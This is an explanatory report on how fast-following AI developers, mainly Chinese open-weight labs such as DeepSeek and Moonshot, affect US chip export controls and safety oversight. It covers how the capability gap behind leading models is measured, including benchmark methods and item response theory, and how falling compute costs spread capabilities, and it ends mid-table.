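# How Fast-Following AI Developers Affect Chip Export Controls and Safety Oversight

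## Leaders, fast followers and the two policies they test

In artificial intelligence (AI), a fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability within months of the developer that reached it first. Fast followers often spend less than the leader did, and many publish their models for anyone to download. Their speed matters for two kinds of policy. Governments restrict the export of AI chips to hold back developers in a rival country, and they press the companies with the most capable models to test those models and guard them against misuse. Both policies work best when few developers can reach the highest level of capability and the rest need a long time to catch up.

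Researchers and officials call that highest level the frontier, though they disagree about what belongs to it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capabilities and training scale, and finds no agreement among them. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit accepted a relative definition, which covers general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced models. Questions about catching up also require a date, so here the frontier means the highest capability any publicly released model has reached by a given date, and a leader is a developer whose model sets that level.

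### How developers build, run and release models

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. Training finds good values for the weights. Software repeatedly feeds the network large amounts of text, images or other data, measures the errors in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Inference comes after training, when the model computes answers to users' questions with its weights fixed.

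Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,000 years to finish such a run alone, so developers divide the work among many thousands of chips. The review estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, the further training that follows the first and largest stage, and from extra compute at inference, which lets a model work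 through intermediate steps before it answers.

Developers release models in two main ways. The weights of a closed model stay on servers run by the developer or a licensed host, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them, which greatly helps researchers and companies with small budgets. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and can use it without being monitored.

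### From o1-preview to R1

On 12 September 2024 the US company OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed the advance to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Accuracy rose with more compute, both in training and at inference. OpenAI chose not to show users the raw chain of reasoning and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

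DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund's side project, released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training method in some detail. DeepSeek took a model it had already trained on ordinary text, gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. In a first experiment, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Further stages made the output more readable and more useful for general tasks. DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use.

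The table below sets the scores that DeepSeek published for R1 beside those that OpenAI had published in September 2024.

| Test | o1-preview | Full o1 (not yet public in September 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students (% correct) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions (% correct) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
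| MMLU, multiple-choice questions across many subjects (% correct) | 92.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |

R1 scored far higher than o1-preview in mathematics and programming, and slightly lower in science and on MMLU. Each company ran the tests under its own conditions, so the small differences mean little, but test conditions are unlikely to explain the large ones. OpenAI already had the results in the full o1 column when it released only the preview, so a leader may be further ahead than its public models suggest.

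*How far behind are open models?* uses scores on 17 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model reaches the same score. R1 reached several of the scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach, each about 4.3 months later.

On some tasks DeepSeek needed even less time, roughly two months. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) dates a trial version, R1-lite-preview, to November 2024, and *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from that period, reported that it performed comparably to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. But the benchmark analysis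 finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, so a lag of 4.3 months is possible but not typical.

### The reaction in January 2025

Financial markets took a week to respond. On Monday 27 January Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, lost close to $600 billion in market value, which DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) called the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. The chip designer Broadcom closed down 17.4%. Shares in electricity companies also fell, because investors had bought them expecting new data centres to need a great deal of power. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) recorded a drop of 20% for Constellation Energy and of more than a quarter for Vistra. By then DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart.

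Price had much to do with it. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for R1 and $2.19 per million output tokens. The prices for o1 were $15 and $60, as VentureBeat noted, or about 27 times as much. DeepSeek had also reported a training cost of under $6 million, though that figure covers only part of what the company spent. If strong models were really so cheap, the world might need fewer chips and power stations than investors had assumed.

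Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, rejected that inference. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", arguing that developers respond to cheaper training by building more capable models, not by buying fewer chips. He also argued that the more important engineering advance was V3, the model underneath R1, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier without comparable alarm. R1 may have drawn more attention simply because users could read its reasoning, in which case the timing of the panic is poor evidence of when the technology advanced.

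The timing was awkward for Washington because President Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme only days before. Meyer (2025) wrote that the administration seemed as surprised as investors. Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for US industry, but also a positive development, since American companies might now get the same results for less money. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the release to the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

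Restrictions on the company itself followed. Congress has barred the use of DeepSeek's tools on its premises since early 2025, according to B.T.'s *USA giver egne myndigheder forbud mod brug af kinesisk AI* (2026). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove them too, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). The stated worry behind the October order was that sensitive information could end up in China, which is a separate issue from how quickly DeepSeek caught up.

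### Chip export controls and safety oversight

Export controls on chips are meant to limit a rival's access to compute. The United States imposed broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and extended them a year later. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes two goals: to keep American technology out of China's military and to preserve the American lead in frontier models. Chips are easier to restrict than ideas, which spread through papers and people, because customs officers can stop physical goods at a border.

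The policy assumes that nobody can reach the frontier without very large amounts of compute, and that a country without the chips will fall behind and stay behind long enough for the lead to be useful. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) called the belief in massive computing power the "animating assumption" of much of the US industry, and took DeepSeek's success as a reason to doubt it. Amodei defended a strong form of the assumption, arguing that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that the controls never had to keep DeepSeek from getting its few tens of thousands of chips.

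Safety oversight instead targets the developers of the most capable models. It consists of laws, voluntary agreements and company policies under which they test their models for dangerous abilities, report what they find and put safeguards in place. Much of it is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the White House meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all of them American. Lawmakers have often tied legal duties to a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above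 which a duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Oversight of this sort assumes that few developers need watching, that regulators can identify them and have authority over them, and that safeguards and defences will be ready before other developers reach the same capabilities. A compute threshold also assumes that a large training run reliably indicates a capable model. *Beyond Training* (2026) disputes this, partly because developers now get some of their gains from inference, and none of the threshold rules it examines attaches any duty to inference.

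The two sets of assumptions overlap, since both policies are easier to carry out if only a handful of companies can afford the necessary compute. But one set can fail without the other. A California start-up that matched the frontier on a small budget would not concern the officials who enforce chip controls, but it might fall outside a safety law written for very large companies. A Chinese company that caught up by buying a vast number of smuggled chips would show that the export rules were weakly enforced, but it would not disprove the assumption that the frontier requires vast numbers of chips. R1 drew so much attention from policymakers partly because it was relevant to both policies. It came from a company that was subject to chip controls and outside the reach of US safety rules, and its weights were free to download.

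### Who leads and who follows

As of December 2026, the frontier is "largely a contest among just three companies": Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Many more developers are behind them, and the following table lists the main ones.

| Location | Developers, with examples of their models |
|---|---|
| United States, leaders | Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini) |
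| United States, others | xAI (Grok), Meta (Llama), Amazon (Nova), Nvidia (Nemotron) |
| China | DeepSeek (V3, R1), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Hunyuan), Xiaomi (MiMo), Meituan (LongCat), Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun |
| Europe | Mistral AI in France (Mistral), public research institutions in Switzerland (Apertus) |
| Elsewhere | Cohere in Canada (Command), LG in South Korea (EXAONE) |

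China has many AI developers, and the strongest of them changes every few months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence shortly after its release in July 2026, according to the Associated Press report *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). A month earlier, the food-delivery company Meituan had released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, while the top American models are mostly closed. American companies also release some open-weight models, and Chan lists Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and a set of OpenAI models among them.

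Developers outside the United States and China get less attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes models from Mistral, Cohere, LG and the Swiss Apertus project among its examples of general-purpose language systems, alongside GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Being included does not prove that these developers are only a few months behind the leaders, and some may not be fast followers. They still matter to both policies because each works under a different government, and a safety rule that binds OpenAI in California does not automatically bind Mistral in Paris.

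A developer can also follow in one field and lead in another. ByteDance does not lead in language models, but its Seedance is among the most capable video generators. American companies also follow one another. When R1 appeared, Amodei observed that several companies could for the time being build good reasoning models, because the method was new and no one had yet spent much on it.

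## How far behind followers are, and how the gap is measured

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier vary widely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put China's gap at "two to three months", and reported a performance difference of about 3%. Chinese developers released better models between those dates, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measure and how they convert it into months or percentages.

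### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier reached the level of the follower's best current model. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Analysts can calculate the backward-looking gap from existing models, but they have to forecast the forward-looking one.

Once a follower has caught up with a particular model, the gap is the same whether measured backward or forward. For R1 and o1-preview, it was 4.3 months. Before the follower catches up, the two measurements can differ considerably. Suppose the frontier rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and a follower that gains 5 points a year is now where the frontier was six months ago. The follower is 5 points behind and needs another year to reach today's frontier, so its backward-looking gap is six months and its forward-looking gap is twelve.

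*How far behind are open models?* uses the backward-looking gap partly to avoid a bias. No open-weight model has yet matched some of the leaders' recent scores, so nobody knows how long matching them will take. If analysts dated each completed lag by when the leader set the score, recent months would contain only short lags, and the gap would seem to be shrinking. Dating each lag by the follower's release avoids this bias, but the result describes leads that have already ended.

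### Why a small percentage can mean many months

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. According to China Daily, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference between the top US and Chinese models at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The 6% reported in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* falls between the last two figures. Percentages from different sources are not interchangeable. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which China Daily also cites, put the US lead at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's figure was probably between 9% and 15%.

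One reason is that a percentage depends on where the scale starts. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it set the scale arbitrarily so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data that Epoch AI published in 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as K2.6, scores 158.2, a difference of 4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's level in November 2025, five months before Moonshot released K2.6. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage difference to 0.6%, but the time gap would still be five months.

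Ordinary benchmarks also have a maximum score of 100%, so strong models score close together on easy tests, and an average made up mostly of those tests will show a small gap. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 100% on one set of high-school competition problems, and both scored 96% on another. The gap was much wider on harder tests. On PortBench, a software test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

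Converting points into months also requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the gap had shrunk in months by July 2026, but added that "the months are denser now", since each one brings more progress. The gap can also be expressed in task length. According to Epoch, when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average in early 2026. If the relationship still held, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could.

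### Putting models on one scale with item response theory

CAISI and Epoch both deal with the ceiling by using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. From the whole pattern of right and wrong answers, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version, a model with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

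p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ, then θ − δ is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. The formula is simpler when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities. Because this ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks, one number per model is enough to compare them.

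CAISI scales its scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 to 1, which means it solves the task about 93% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for a hard task and an easy one.

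| Task | V4 succeeds | V4's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| Medium | 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The same difference in capability produces a gap of 51 percentage points on the hard task and 9 on the easy one. Real benchmarks mix tasks of many difficulties, so their averages seldom differ by as much as the scores in the medium row. CAISI gives each of the two capability scores a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true ratio of odds probably lies between 11 and 18.

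The last step is to convert the gap in points into a gap in time. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a straight trend line to each country's record-setting models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

The formula makes the strong simplifying assumption that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. Epoch's index estimates a slope for each whole benchmark, so a benchmark that distinguishes poorly between similar models counts for less. Neither method can properly describe a model with uneven abilities. Epoch cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

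### The main estimates

CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) puts the model's general capability on par with that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, a gap of about six months. CAISI published the assessment on 17 July, one day after Moonshot announced a larger model, Kimi K3.

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model then available and measured how long it had been since the leading US model scored no higher, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and peaked at 14 months just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Epoch used a similar daily method for open-weight models from any country, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026.

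| Source | Follower and baseline | Period | Method | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models | April 2026 | Item response theory, 16 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against US models | June 2026 | Item response theory, 15 benchmarks | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model against best US model | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, averaged over days | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
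| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model against best closed model | January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models against closed models | 2026 | Time between first crossings of the same score, 17 benchmarks | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |

### Why the estimates differ

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap since July 2024 is almost the same whether all open-weight models are counted or only Chinese ones. Before then, the gap was notably larger for Chinese models alone because the best open-weight models came from elsewhere. This helps explain why Epoch's average gap for China is seven months, while its average for all open-weight models between January 2023 and October 2025 was only three.

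The rule for deciding when a follower has caught up has a larger effect on the measured gap. In its 2026 analysis of open-weight models, Epoch counted a follower as level with an older frontier model unless the older model was better by a statistically significant margin. Because ECI scores are uncertain, this rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the follower's estimated score to be higher than the older model's, the average gap grew from four months to six.

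New models arrive in steps, so analysts must also choose which release to count from. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and lower than Gemini 3 Pro. It was more than eight months behind if counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025, but five months behind if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first frontier model that was clearly better. Epoch counts from the later date, while CAISI's comparison of V4 with GPT-5 counts from the release of the model it matched. CAISI's eight-month gap and Epoch's four-month gap from the same spring therefore differ much less than they seem to.

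The remaining differences come mostly from the tests. CAISI gives equal weight to each domain it tests, and its V4 evaluation covered five. Abstract reasoning had only one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counted as much as three mathematics tests combined. ARC-AGI-2 was one of V4's weakest results, and it is missing from the tests listed for GLM-5.2. On the tests given to both models, GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4, except on one cybersecurity test, where it scored seven points higher. Some of the fall in the gap from eight months to six may therefore be due to the change in tests.

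### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Benchmark choice mattered even more for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building web pages and other user interfaces). It added that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* noted that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

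In the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) examined the results Moonshot had published for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents. K3 also scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot had left out of its results.

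scaling01 then calculated the gap on two general indexes. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, where K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, it fell between two OpenAI models from February and March 2026, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines through each country's record-setting models gave longer gaps on both indexes, of 2.9 and 6.1 months. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general capability. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably prefer it. For judging a national lead the ECI is the better guide, and thezvi reached a similar answer by less formal means: at least four months, with six as the best guess.

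In late October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a more thoroughly trained version of K3. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model's score as 55, the fourth highest of the models compared. In *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) put it 3 points behind the best American model.

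That near-tie lasted less than six weeks. By 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models are the most likely explanation, though a revision of the index could also have contributed. EconoTimes also reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a proprietary US model within 93 days on a different measure, the Progress Index. A model can match the level that the best models reached three months earlier and still trail them by a wide margin in score if they have just improved sharply.

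Other estimates from November are less favourable to the followers. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity alone.

### A forecast for matching Claude Mythos Preview

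scaling01 also made a forward-looking estimate. Its target was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Epoch had no score for that model, so scaling01 converted results from Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at an ECI of 161. Fable 5, which followed in June, scored 160, so matching Mythos Preview means roughly the same as matching Fable 5.

The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on about 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The 90% band runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The trends for individual companies reach 161 earlier, on 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai. All of these waits are longer than K3's backward-looking gap of about five months, as one would expect if Chinese models were improving more slowly than American ones on this index.

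As of early December 2026, none of the central dates has arrived. The most relevant evidence so far is K3.1 Pro, which outscored GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than Mythos Preview. This suggests that Moonshot may be ahead of the national trend line. But the result comes from the Artificial Analysis index, which had made K3 look about three months closer to the frontier than the ECI did. K3.1 Pro trails today's leaders by 11 or 12 points, but that gap does not count against the forecast because the target is a model from April.

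The projected dates are less certain than the 90% band suggests. The band treats Mythos Preview's score of 161 as exact, but scaling01 gives a range of 158 to 166. Moonshot had been gaining about 14 points a year, so a true score of 166 would push its projected date more than four months later. The straight-line projection also assumes a constant pace, while scaling01 counts one or two changes of pace in the past five years, including the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

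### Training towards public benchmarks

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and developers can train models on similar tasks to raise their scores. Followers may do this more than leaders. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was level with a model that was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Epoch accepts that heavier training towards benchmarks by open-weight developers may make its estimates of the gap too small.

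The 17-benchmark analysis offers some support for the same conclusion, since its private tests show a gap nearly twice as long as its public ones. The comparison is limited because the two sets share no benchmarks and cover different skills. All three reasoning benchmarks, for instance, are private, so followers might score badly on them because they are worse at reasoning, not because the questions are secret.

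Leaders may have an unfair advantage on some private tests too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The operators of ARC-AGI test closed models through the developers' own services, so those developers receive the puzzles. Developers of open-weight models don't, because their models are run on other companies' machines. Both arrangements could raise the leaders' scores and make the gap look longer than it is.

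CAISI's two software tests allow a somewhat closer comparison. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, V4 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%, so their odds of success differed by a factor of about 1.5. On the private PortBench, the factor was about 4.5. The gap is far larger on the private test even though comparing odds removes most of the ceiling effect. However, SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing existing code, while PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, so secrecy may account for only part of the difference.

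Benchmarks of both kinds favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, because tests are easiest to build from them. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that leaders, with more business customers and more varied data, are further ahead in real work than on any test. That is plausible, but benchmark scores can't show whether it is true.

### Outside hosts and unreleased models

Some companies that host open-weight models run them badly. Testers who want to keep their questions away from Chinese companies often use third-party hosts that promise not to store data. A software fault at such a host can lower a model's scores slightly without anyone noticing, and it would widen the measured gap most on private tests. CAISI avoided outside hosts by running V4 and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers under its own control, with the developers' recommended settings. As a check, it reproduced DeepSeek's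 published score on GPQA Diamond, and Z.ai's on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. Because these tests consist of short questions and answers, they could miss a fault that appears only in long sessions with tools, and V4 did particularly badly on some tests that involve such sessions.

Leaders' unreleased models also make the gap hard to measure. The online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* began by noting that Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53. That suggests a gap of about two months. A reply objected that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it, and concluded that the true gap was about six months. scaling01 confirms that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks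 before its launch.

The objection is sound, but it applies to a different kind of gap. A backward-looking gap depends on when the leader first reached the follower's present level, and Mythos does not change that date because it was far above K2.6. It does mean that the leader was further ahead in score than the public could see. Correcting the backward-looking gap would require knowing when Anthropic finished Opus 4.6, and developers rarely publish such dates. The public gap is the relevant one for buyers, who can use only what is on sale, but it may seriously mislead a government that wants to know which country has the strongest AI.

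### Can a US agency judge Chinese models fairly?

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers American export controls, so it is hardly a neutral judge of China's progress. It chooses the tests and their weights. PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 looks weakest, is private, so outsiders cannot repeat it. DeepSeek could fairly object that a different selection of tests would have shown a shorter lag, as its own selection did.

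CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It has also published many results unfavourable to American companies. It found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable US model, on five of seven benchmarks. In a December 2025 CAISI evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on seven of eight tests. CAISI's scores also don't appear to favour the leaders. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were about six points lower than the official ones, although CAISI averages the scores differently.

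Committing to the tests in advance prevents CAISI from dropping a benchmark after seeing an awkward result, but its original choice of tests could still be slanted. Independent work is a better safeguard. CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, but the resulting *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. For general capability, the best outside check is the 17-benchmark analysis, which relied mostly on data collected by Epoch and found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both used ARC-AGI-2, but their agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI's eight-month estimate is mainly a product of national bias.

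## Why a capability gets cheaper to reproduce

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls every year. Training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as rising compute efficiency, meaning that the same spending on training compute produces a better model. Followers can then afford to reproduce old capabilities, while leaders can use the same improvements to reach new ones first.

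### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer first turns money into compute, then turns compute into a trained model. Pilz and colleagues write the first step as b = f_h(i), where i is spending in dollars, b is the number of operations it buys, and f_h depends on chip prices. The second step is p = f_a(b), where p is performance and f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Together they give

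p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Over time, new chips perform more operations for the same money, and new algorithms achieve better performance with the same number of operations.

If spending stays fixed, performance therefore rises each year (the performance effect). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. If that level costs $10 million this year, the same sum will buy higher performance next year. Since performance increases with spending, a smaller sum will then be enough for the original level.

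Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three kinds of developer: large investors who try to advance the frontier, secondary developers with smaller but substantial budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little compute. Suppose their yearly budgets are $100 million, $10 million and $100,000. A new capability costs $100 million in year 0, and the cost of any fixed level of performance then falls by a factor of 4.5 each year (1.5 from hardware times 3 from algorithms).

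| Year | Cost of the capability | Developers that can afford it | What the leader's $100 million buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | Large investor | $100 million |
| 1 | $22 million | Large investor | $450 million |
| 2 | $4.9 million | Large investor, secondary developer | $2 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 million | Large investor, secondary developer | $9 billion |
| 4 | $240,000 | Large investor, secondary developer | $41 billion |
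| 5 | $54,000 | All three | $185 billion |

By year 5, even the smallest developer has the capability. But the large investor is now training models that would have cost $185 billion in year 0, and it still has 1,000 times the smallest developer's resources.

The example makes three assumptions that aren't quite true, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge: budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Leaders have raised their spending fastest. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Leaders also keep many of their algorithms secret, and some design their own chips. Followers, however, can skip much of the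 training by using open-weight models, and they can also train on the outputs of a leader's models.

### How fast hardware and software improve

Hardware is the easier part to measure. Developers train mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. For the GPUs most used in machine learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 40% a year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates slightly faster growth since 2023, at 49% a year after inflation. Chip prices have risen, but performance has risen much faster. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A developer gets these gains only by buying or renting new chips, so export controls can withhold some of them.

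Estimates for software, meaning algorithms and training data, are much less certain. The best-known older estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. More recently, Epoch AI analysed frontier models on its capabilities index, and its *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that includes post-training. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted trend lines to the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, reports an experiment with small models.

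| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
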